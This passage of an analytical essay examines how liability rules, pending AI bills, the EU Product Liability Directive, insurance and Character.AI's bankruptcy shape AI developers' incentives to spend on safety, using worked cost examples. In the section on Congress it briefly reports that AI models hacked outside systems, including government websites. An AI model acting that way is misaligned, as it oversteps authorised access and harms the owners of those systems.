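Keeping audit reports out of court would not be enough to fix the problem in the last row. Even if an audited developer never paid any damages, the safety work would cost it $3 million, while staying ignorant would cost only $2 million.

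A liability rule rewards safety work only if skipping an audit costs a developer more than doing one and fixing what it finds. If audited developers must always compensate victims, the audit and fix save money only when victims of unaudited systems win more than 70 percent of the time. If the audit and fix are a complete defense, the threshold falls to 30 percent. Courts can raise the victims' success rate by considering what a developer should have known, so that victims can win even when there are no test records. The phrase "knew or should have known" in a bill can therefore affect safety spending more than the size of the fine does.

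### Strict liability

Strict liability rewards even precautions that a judge cannot check. Suppose the audit costs $1 million and the fix costs $2 million. A court can easily confirm that the audit took place but cannot tell whether the fix was any good. Under negligence, the developer might pay for the audit, skip the fix and still persuade the court that it was careful. The chance of harm would stay at 10 percent. Under strict liability, doing both would give the developer the lowest total cost, at $7 million, compared with $10 million for doing neither and $11 million for the audit alone.

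Strict liability also affects how widely a developer releases a product. Shavell distinguishes the level of care from the level of activity. In Trout's driving example, care is how cautiously someone drives each mile, and activity is how many miles they drive. A careful driver who causes an accident generally owes nothing under negligence, and so has no legal reason to drive less.

An AI developer might consider offering its audited system to a new group of customers, which would earn it $1 million and cause $4 million of expected harm. Under negligence it would go ahead, because it has taken reasonable care and so would not be liable for the harm. Under strict liability it would hold back, because it would have to pay for the harm and would expect to lose $3 million. If the release is worth another $2 million to the customers, holding back is the right decision, since the total benefit of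 $3 million is less than the harm. If it is worth another $10 million to them, strict liability has prevented a useful release.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should apply strict liability to the training and release of advanced AI systems, as they do to blasting and other abnormally dangerous activities, because nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe. Strict liability would also give developers a reason to invent better precautions, which negligence rules rarely do.

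Weil also proposes a new use for punitive damages. Some disasters would cost more than any company could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot fully deter companies from risking them. When a smaller accident could easily have been much worse, he would have courts add punitive damages to account for the harm the company could not have paid for. Suppose a system has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and its developer could pay only $50 billion. The expected harm it could not pay for is 0.1 percent of $950 billion, or $950 million. If there is also a 10 percent chance of a smaller accident that reveals the same danger, a punitive award of $9.5 billion for that accident would add the missing $950 million to the developer's expected liability.

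The calculation requires a court to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and experts disagree enormously about such chances. Existing law is another obstacle, because punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. If the smaller accident caused $10 million of harm, Weil's award would be 950 times the compensation.

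The advocacy group Future of Life Institute (2026) published a narrower model bill in July. It would make the companies that train or control frontier models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, without requiring victims to prove a defect. University researchers, startups and ordinary users would be exempt. The bill presumably wouldn't cover the suits over suicides and false accusations, so it would do little to encourage better self-harm filters.

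### Negligence and the Hand formula

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a federal appeals case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if

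**B < P·L**

In the AI example, B is $3 million and P·L is $10 million, so a developer that skipped the work would be negligent. Economists usually refine the formula by comparing B with the harm that the precaution would prevent, here $6 million. This matters when precautions are expensive. If the work cost $8 million, a court that compared that cost with the full $10 million would require the work, even though it would prevent only $6 million of harm. The developer would do the work to avoid $10 million in expected liability, and society would lose $2 million. Under strict liability, the developer would correctly skip the work, because doing it would raise the developer's total cost from $10 million to $12 million.

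When courts get the standard about right, negligence rewards the safety work with $7 million, compared with $3 million under strict liability, so a developer that somewhat underestimates the danger still has a strong reason to do the work. Courts can also apply negligence to new technology without waiting for a statute. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026 that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" for this, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Ohm nevertheless urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

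Court errors can eliminate the advantage. Suppose courts hold careless developers liable in only 40 percent of cases and wrongly hold careful ones liable in 25 percent. Skipping the safety work would then cost $4 million (40 percent of $10 million), and doing it would also cost $4 million ($3 million plus 25 percent of $4 million). Nobody knows the real error rates for chatbot cases, because no jury has yet decided a design case against a developer.

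### When immunity might be worth its cost

The strongest economic argument for immunity is that liability can drive valuable products off the market. Suppose the AI system in the example earns its developer $5 million before safety spending and liability, and is worth a further $50 million to its users. Under strict liability, the developer's lowest cost is $7 million, so it withdraws the system. Society loses $48 million, which is the total benefit of $55 million minus the $7 million cost of the safety work and the remaining harm. Under immunity, the developer keeps selling the system and skips the safety work, which leaves society only $3 million worse off than if it had done the work. However, the victims bear all $10 million of the expected harm.

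Negligence does better than either in this example. The safety work costs $3 million, so a careful developer can keep offering the product and still make a $2 million profit. Immunity beats negligence only if lawsuits are so expensive or unpredictable that careful developers withdraw their products too. If this developer expected to spend another $3 million defending itself, its total cost would be $6 million and it would withdraw the system.

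Politicians more often defend light rules by pointing to competition with China, as the Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst did at the September 30 hearing. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, similarly predicts that new liability would set back American AI and the economy. Competition is a weaker argument against liability than against limits on research, because a Chinese company that sells a chatbot to Americans can also be sued in the United States. But collecting the award might be difficult, and liability could still leave American companies with less money for research.

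### Safe harbors that keep up with new dangers

In the example, a safe harbor gives the developer the same $7 million reward as a negligence rule, and the developer knows in advance what it has to do to qualify. An audit that might have been evidence against the developer under the knowledge rule also becomes its defense under a safe harbor.

The developer's incentives then depend on which conditions the law lists. If the law requires an audit but no fix, the developer pays $1 million for the audit and has no legal reason to spend another $2 million on the fix. The list can also become outdated. Suppose researchers later develop a better test that costs another $2 million and lowers the chance of harm from 4 percent to 1 percent. A developer under strict liability would adopt it, since its total cost would fall from $7 million to $6 million. For a developer already protected by the old list,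 the test would only add $2 million in costs.

Ohio dealt with a similar problem in a 2018 law on data breaches. A business that follows a recognized cybersecurity standard gets a defense against some lawsuits, but when the standard changes, the business must comply with the new version within a fixed period to keep the defense. An early version of California's SB 813 in 2025 would have given AI developers a similar defense in some injury suits if private bodies approved by the state had certified their models. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

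A partial safe harbor may work better than a complete one. Suppose audited developers pay normal compensation and unaudited ones pay double. Skipping the work would then cost $20 million and doing it would cost $7 million, a saving of $13 million. The audited developer would still pay for the remaining harm, so it would also have a reason to adopt the better test. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) reaches a compatible view about AI agents. It compares approaches based on blame, markets and quick relief for victims, and concludes that the difficult part is deciding how to combine them.

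### Where current laws and bills fit

Few actual laws match one row of the first table exactly. The closest matches, as of December 5, 2026, are:

| Law or proposal | Closest rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Strict liability for defective products | Covers products marketed from December 9, 2026 |
| California AB 316 | Any rule, minus one excuse | In force since January 1, 2026 |
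| AI LEAD Act | Negligence, plus strict liability for defects | In a Senate committee |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Negligence, with a test of knowledge | Introduced by October 1, 2026 |
| RISE Act | Safe harbor for publishing information | Introduced in June 2025; not law |
| Florida attorney general's plan | Liability for the chatbot's conduct, with fines | Proposal |
| White House framework | Immunity for other people's misuse | Recommendation to Congress |

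The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. Sponsors would have to introduce these bills again.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, 2025). It also treats software as a product and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer (DataGuidance, *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal*), which settles an issue that American courts are still debating.

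The developer owes money for an injury only if the victim shows that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. An audit that leads to a fix can therefore help the developer both by preventing injuries and by making the product less likely to count as defective.

Two procedural rules, which Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes as novel, could have more effect on record-keeping. If a victim presents a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the injury, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove and the claim is likely to be right. The developer may rebut either presumption.

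The disclosure duty covers only evidence the developer has, so by itself it could encourage a company not to run tests. The presumption for complex products counters that incentive, because a developer with no test results has little evidence to rebut it. Suppose victims win 80 percent of cases against unaudited developers and 50 percent against audited ones. Testing then lowers expected costs from $8 million to $5 million.

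Developers also have a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is objective, so a developer cannot use the defense just because it was unaware of what others knew. But EU countries may limit the defense, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that their draft laws already differ on the defense and on disclosure. A developer selling one model across Europe may have to prepare for the strictest version.

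The directive works through national laws, which all 27 members must have in place by December 9, but some will be late. Austria published a draft only on October 23, and its government had not sent a bill to parliament when Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) last reported. Until a country passes its law, a victim there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. Reed Smith notes that products already on the market stay under the old rules. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm and damage to private property or data. It does not cover defamation or copying, so it gives developers no new reason to filter false accusations or song lyrics.

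### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. According to JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, Air Canada lost a Canadian case in which it made a similar argument, that its customer service chatbot was a separate legal entity.

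If courts accepted this excuse half the time, it would remove the incentive in the strict liability row. Skipping the safety work would cost $5 million, and so would doing it ($3 million plus half of $4 million). Accepting the excuse would also reward developers for giving their systems more freedom and supervising them less, since both could strengthen the excuse.

AB 316 does not create a new claim or change the standard of care. A developer can still argue that its system did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame. The law therefore does not affect OpenAI's causation defense in the suicide cases.

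### The bills in Congress

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill sponsored by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would create a federal right to sue AI developers. Plaintiffs could sue a developer for designing a system carelessly, warning users inadequately or breaking an express promise. A developer whose system was defective and unreasonably dangerous would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care." PolicySoup's bill tracker lists the bill as still in the Judiciary Committee, which received it in September 2025.

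The bill's definition of design includes choosing the training data and "training, testing, auditing, and fine-tuning," so a plaintiff could argue that a poor audit was careless design. In warning cases, a developer would be responsible for risks it should have foreseen as well as those it knew about. Breaking a safety regulation would make a product defective with respect to the risks the regulation addresses, but following one would not guarantee protection from liability. A developer that complies with an outdated regulation would therefore still have a reason to do more.

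The bill would also apply to suits filed after it became law even if the harm happened before then, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. That might compensate more victims, but a developer cannot change how it tested a model before releasing it years ago. This part of the bill would raise expected liability without encouraging much new safety work, except on old products still in use.

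Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy have since proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems, including government websites. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported its introduction on October 1. The bill would amend the main federal law against hacking. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) says a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An agent's operator would be liable for knowingly letting it recklessly cause damage.

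Those conditions resemble the version of the knowledge rule in which good safeguards are a complete defense, so testing would be worthwhile in the example if careless developers lost more than 30 percent of the time. Laboratories already publish results on their models' hacking skills, so few could plausibly say they had no reason to suspect that their models had such skills. The criminal penalties are harder to assess. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. That risk may persuade some of them to approve more safeguards and others to avoid seeing the test results. Ohm also warned that hacking laws can be difficult to apply to AI because they often require proof of intent.

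Market pressure protects third parties least. The CLAIM Act, a draft that Representative Lori Trahan released on October 7, would make it easier for them to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, by contrast, would protect developers from some lawsuits over errors by AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use in their work. In return, developers would have to publish their models' specifications, PYMNTS reports. The protection would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct, according to NBC News.

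Lummis argues that the professionals would remain responsible for their advice and could use the published information to choose their tools. This could work if a hospital understood the specifications well. A hospital that expected to pay for the $10 million of harm in the example would pay up to $6 million more for the audited system, so the developer would recover its $3 million. But if the hospital could not tell a safe system from a dangerous one, the developer would gain by publishing the documents and skipping the fix.

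### Florida's proposal

Florida's attorney general, who has sued OpenAI, is also asking for a state law. It would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and an outside monitor on companies whose chatbots take part in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. Forkast says the plan builds on Florida's law against aiding and abetting, under which anyone who helps with a crime counts as a principal. The state would judge the chatbot by its words and actions, and its owners, distributors and others who profit from it could be liable.

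If the developer's own care were irrelevant, the rule would resemble strict liability with larger payments. If fines added $200 million to the $100 million of harm, the developer's expected cost would be $30 million without the safety work and $15 million with it. Because it would pay three times the harm, it would be willing to spend up to $18 million to prevent $6 million of harm, and blocking innocent questions about guns or medicines might be one of the cheapest ways to do so.

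The monitor is the more promising part of the plan. A person inside the company could see whether it had fixed a fault, which a judge often cannot. But the monitor would start work only after a crime, so it could prevent only later ones. Florida's legislature does not begin its next regular session until March 2027.

### What federal preemption would change

Congress can preempt (replace or cancel) state law. The White House's March 2026 recommendations call for a federal framework to "prevent a fragmented patchwork of state regulations" (quoted in Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). A single standard would spare developers from redesigning one product for 50 states and might leave more money for testing. An executive order alone cannot preempt state law. Kempe argued in Bloomberg Government that President Trump's earlier order against state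 AI laws still left companies exposed to ordinary lawsuits.

The effect on safety depends on which state laws Congress overrides. If it overrides only AI-specific regulations, injury suits continue under general state law. If it also bars negligence and product-defect claims without replacing them, the immunity row applies to developers. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would do much less. It would create a federal duty of care, override some state AI rules and let states offer stronger protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

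In September, senators were negotiating a different bill that would create a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The power to block models could replace some of the incentive from lawsuits. If a blocked release would cost a developer $200 million, and skipping the audit created a 5 percent chance of a block, skipping it would have the same $10 million expected cost as under strict liability. But the incentive would disappear if officials stopped asking for proof, and it would not compensate injured people.

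The White House framework also recommends that developers not be held responsible when third parties misuse their tools, The Fulcrum reports. The best argument for this exemption is that the person who commits a crime is usually easier to identify and more to blame than the developer. But the same audit may reduce both misuse and accidents. Suppose strict liability applies only to accidents, and misuse accounts for 60 percent of the harm in the example. The developer would then expect to pay $4 million without the audit and $4.6 million with it ($3 million for the audit plus 40 percent of the remaining $4 million in expected harm). It would skip the audit, which would also make the accidents it is still liable for more likely.

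## What weakens the link between court awards and safety spending?

Many AI startups could not pay whatever a court ordered, although the comparison of liability rules assumed that any developer could. Even a rich developer may pass the cost on to an insurer or its customers, or cause harm that nobody can prove.

### Developers that cannot pay

A company that cannot pay a full award is judgment-proof, and the unpaid part does not deter it. In the strict liability example, $3 million of safety work lowered the chance of a $100 million harm from 10 percent to 4 percent, for a net expected saving of $3 million to the developer. A developer with only $20 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected cost is $2 million without the work (10 percent of $20 million) and $3.8 million with it ($3 million plus 4 percent of $20 million). The work would still prevent $6 million of expected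 harm, but the developer would save $1.8 million by skipping it.

| Developer's assets | Strict liability: cost without / with the work | Negligence: cost without / with the work |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $2M / $3.8M | $2M / $3M |
| $40 million | $4M / $4.6M | $4M / $3M |
| $100 million | $10M / $7M | $10M / $3M |

Under strict liability, the safety work is financially worthwhile only for a developer with more than $50 million in assets. Under negligence, if the work is a complete defense, the threshold falls to $30 million, because a developer that does the work owes nothing, while under strict liability the work only reduces its risk. Shavell described this advantage of negligence in a 1986 article on judgment-proof companies.

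"Assets" here means everything the owners stand to lose, including the value of the business. A startup with little cash but good prospects may therefore be careful, but less careful as its prospects fade. Owners can also limit what they can lose by putting a risky product in a separate company, since courts seldom make shareholders pay a company's debts.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company Megan Garcia sued, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganizes or sells itself. The company had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its assets were between $50 million and $100 million, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen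 suicides* (2026). Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023.

Character.AI told the court that its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement," had left it without enough cash to continue in its present form. The costs seem to have mattered more. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites the chief executive's declaration that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. In August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company considered the business unsustainable even without its legal problems. The case is weak evidence that lawsuits destroy AI startups, though legal pressure may also have reduced the company's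 revenue by pushing it to restrict teenagers' use.

Character.AI had lost much of its value before the first lawsuit over a user's death. In 2024, weeks before Garcia sued, its founders and dozens of employees moved to Google in a $2.7 billion deal (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Press reports at the time said the deal bought out the company's investors, and it is hard for later victims to recover money paid to investors.

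Disney made an opening bid of $20 million for a license to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reported on December 2 that Disney had won the license and certain legal claims for $20 million, and that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the chatbot platform with a bid of over $32 million. The platform bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The sales still need the court's approval, and a hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8.

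People with injury claims may not recover much from a bankrupt developer. A bankruptcy filing pauses most lawsuits against the company, and the people suing usually become unsecured creditors, who are paid after the costs of the bankruptcy and any lenders with collateral. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposes selling the company's assets "free and clear" of claims. This generally means that the buyer does not take on the old injury claims and claimants must seek a share of the sale money instead. Bot Mutiny found nothing in the early filings about how the company would treat the lawsuits.

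Suppose the sales raise $52 million, and bankruptcy costs and secured lenders take $12 million. If injury claims total $50 million and other unsecured debts total another $50 million, every unsecured creditor would receive 40 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $5 million claim would get $2 million. Victims may also be able to collect from an insurer or a richer defendant, which is one reason it mattered that Garcia also sued Google. The terms of the company's settlements with Garcia and four other families are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether those families were paid before the filing.

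The bankruptcy also put the company's safety measures in doubt. On October 14 a group of state attorneys general told the court the conditions they wanted any buyer to meet, including age checks that do not rely on users' stated birthdates, crisis safeguards and the removal of characters that pose as doctors or therapists. They warned that the ban on open-ended chats for minors "could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser," according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

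Forty-two attorneys general challenged the sale terms on November 23 (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats*, 2026). They objected that Smirks and Pangs was only ten days old and that the sale contract named no parent company or investors. Under the terms announced in December, accounts of users under 18 will not transfer, which meets one of the states' demands, but the states say the company probably misclassified many minors as adults. Smirks and Pangs says it will maintain the platform's safety standards. It would be liable for harm that it itself causes, but a future victim cannot yet know whether it could pay.

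### What insurance could add

Liability insurance could restore the incentive that a judgment-proof developer lacks. Suppose a law required the developer with $20 million of assets to buy $100 million of cover. If the insurer set the premium equal to the claims it expected to pay, it would charge $10 million without the safety work and $4 million with it. The work costs $3 million, so doing it would save the developer $3 million overall, the same as for a rich developer under strict liability. Few such developers would buy the cover voluntarily, because their expected loss without it is only $2 million.

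The premium rewards safety only if the insurer can tell whether the developer did the safety work. If the insurer charged everyone $7 million, the developer would save nothing on its premium by spending $3 million on safety. An insured company might then take less care than an uninsured one, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by leaving part of each loss with the policyholder, by inspecting the business and by refusing claims from companies that break the policy's conditions. After ransomware losses rose around 2020, many cyber insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, having asked for much less before.

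Trout's 2025 paper on regulation by insurance weighs examples of insurers making their policyholders safer against examples of insurers making them less safe. It finds that insurance can improve safety most where a company would otherwise take too little care because it cannot pay for the harm, is racing competitors or underestimates the danger. The potential benefit is greatest for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the company's customers.

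Trout thinks frontier AI fits this description but doubts that the market will produce the benefit on its own. Trout suggests requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialized insurer or a mutual, which its policyholders own. Members of a mutual pay for one another's disasters, so they have a reason to inspect one another. Trout would not accept a pure captive, an insurer that covers only the company that owns it, because the company would in effect be paying itself.

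Ordinary insurers have been moving away from covering AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for some professional and management policies. Insurers worry that a single fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, and they have little past data for setting premiums.

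When an insurance policy excludes a loss, a company with ample assets has to bear it, so the company has a full incentive to prevent the loss. A startup with too few assets to pay an award is still judgment-proof, and it also loses an insurer that might have demanded an audit.

The largest developers are underinsured too. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors. California also bars insurers from covering willful wrongdoing or punitive damages, so companies must pay those awards themselves, but victims can go unpaid if the company has no money.

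### Liability passed between provider and deployer

Many companies deploy a model that another company provides, and a contract can move the cost of an accident from one to the other. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then bargains over its access fee, decides how much safety training to add and competes for customers. A firm's cost per unit of sales is

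**c = a + b / N^β, where N = k + (n + 1)^ρ**

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b / N^β is the extra cost caused by imperfect safety training. N is the effective amount of safety data, k is the number of examples the firm collects, and n is the number the provider collects. The provider's examples count for less because they are less relevant to the firm's business. If ρ were 0.5, a million of them would be worth about a thousand of the firm's own. But they help every firm, unlike a firm's own examples, which help only that firm.

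In the basic model, only the deploying firms pay for accidents. The provider benefits from a safer AI model only through higher fees, and it may invest too little because bargaining gives it only part of the gain. If $3 million of safety work saves the firms $6 million, the provider profits only if it captures more than half of the saving. The firms have a stronger incentive, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Tsoy finds that the firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit.

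Making the provider liable may not solve the problem, since Tsoy reports that an extension with a liable provider works similarly. Bargaining may explain this, because a provider that has to pay for accidents will charge more for access. If the two sides split their joint gain equally, the provider keeps $3 million of the $6 million saving whichever of them the victims sue.

That reasoning assumes that both sides can judge how safe the model is and that both can pay for the harm. A startup with few assets will not pay much extra for a safer model, because it could not pay for most accidents anyway. Making the provider liable would then increase safety spending, but in other cases it could reduce it. Suppose a deployer could prevent $3 million of harm with a $1 million filter. If only the provider is liable and the contract does not require the filter, the deployer saves $1 million by leaving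 it out.

Regulation can also have opposite effects in different models. Tsoy cites work by Laufer and colleagues that models one provider and one firm, where a weak safety rule can reduce total investment. In Tsoy's model, which includes competition and detailed bargaining, a minimum safety level raises investment, although a strict minimum could drive the provider out of the market. Neither result is much evidence about disasters, since Tsoy's model covers only less serious errors such as toxic language and unqualified advice.

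Contracts that cover a customer's losses can preserve both sides' incentives for safety by setting conditions. In 2023 Microsoft promised to cover business customers' copyright losses from its AI products if they used its built-in filters. This gives Microsoft a reason to improve the filters and customers a reason to leave them on.

### Secret settlements and slow courts

Every developer could see that Anthropic paid authors about $3,000 per book, because a judge has to approve a class settlement. Other chatbot companies don't know how much Garcia received, because that settlement was secret. They may overestimate the amount as easily as underestimate it, so secrecy does not always reduce deterrence. But it keeps those companies from seeing evidence about which safeguard would have helped, and parents may not learn of a danger that the documents would have revealed. Both parties may still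 prefer secrecy, because the company avoids encouraging other claims and can pay the family more in return.

Courts also rule much more slowly than developers release new models. Thomson Reuters waited six years for its appeal victory over Ross, and the Authors Guild's suit against OpenAI still had no fair use ruling in November 2026, after more than three years. By the time a court decides whether a model was defective, the developer has usually replaced it several times. The ruling can still guide later products if they raise the same design question, such as when to end a conversation about suicide.

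Delay also makes an award cheaper. A startup whose investors expect 25 percent a year would treat a $10 million payment due in five years as costing about $3.3 million today. Courts often add interest, but usually at a much lower rate. The managers responsible may also have left by then, as Character.AI's founders had. Egypt Independent reports that the chief executive hired in 2025 to improve the company's reputation on safety joined Disney a month before the bankruptcy. Delay matters less when filing a suit is enough to prompt a change, as it may have been when OpenAI promised parental controls on the day the Raines sued.

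### Harms that courts cannot trace

A plaintiff has to show that the chatbot more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose 100 users would have suffered a certain injury anyway, and a chatbot causes 30 more. If nothing distinguishes the cases, the chance that it caused any particular injury is 30 in 130, or 23 percent. All 130 plaintiffs would lose, and the developer would pay nothing for the 30 injuries it caused. If the chatbot instead caused 150 injuries, the chance would be 60 percent, and all 250 plaintiffs could win, including the 100 it had not harmed.

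Deterrence can therefore be close to zero until a product more than doubles a risk, at which point it jumps. Chat logs can reduce the problem in individual cases. Courts could also award each plaintiff a share of the loss equal to the probability of causation. In the first example, the developer would pay 23 percent of all 130 losses, which equals the 30 that the chatbot caused. American courts have allowed proportional awards only in limited situations, such as some cases where medical negligence reduced a patient's chance of recovery.

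### Claims that arbitration clauses keep out of court

Many companies' terms of use require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator and forbid class actions. At the Senate hearing where Garcia testified in September 2025, another mother said Character.AI had forced her into arbitration and had argued that its terms limited its liability to $100. The company denied that it had asserted that limit.

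Arbitration is usually confidential and sets no precedent, and a small claim may not be worth bringing alone. But an arbitration clause generally binds only people who accepted the terms, so it does not stop a songwriter, a person defamed by a chatbot or the victim of a user's violence from suing. Minors can also often cancel contracts they have signed. Arbitration therefore weakens deterrence mainly for harms to adult users. Even for those harms, companies typically pay most of the arbitration fees, so thousands of simultaneous claims can cost them more than a class action would.

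### Open weights

Anyone can run an open-weight model without its safeguards, so a victim may be unable to identify who ran it. If someone else altered the model, the victim may also be unable to show that the original developer caused the harm. The developer may also release the model for free, in which case it cannot recover its safety spending through an access fee, as the provider in Tsoy's model can.

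More of the responsibility then falls on the company that builds a product with the weights, which may be a startup with few assets. Character.AI had switched to adapting open-weight models to save money, according to Bot Mutiny. The EU's new product liability rules similarly exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that puts such software in its product can be liable for the software's defects.

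### Harms too large for any award

Even the richest developer could not pay the damages from a large enough disaster. A company that could pay at most $50 billion has little financial reason to care whether an accident costs $200 billion or $1 trillion, because either would bankrupt it. Liability may still encourage it to make the accident less likely, but not to limit the damage. Weil's proposal for extra punitive damages after smaller accidents would help only if a smaller accident happened before the large one.

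Nuclear power offers a partial precedent. American operators must buy about $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, they all contribute to a pool that brings the total to about $16 billion. The pool pays victims more than one operator's insurance could and gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. A pool of the same size for AI developers would cover less than 2 percent of a $1 trillion disaster. Shavell argued in 1984 that safety regulation has an advantage over liability when companies cannot pay for the harm they might cause, because a regulator can require precautions before anyone gets hurt.
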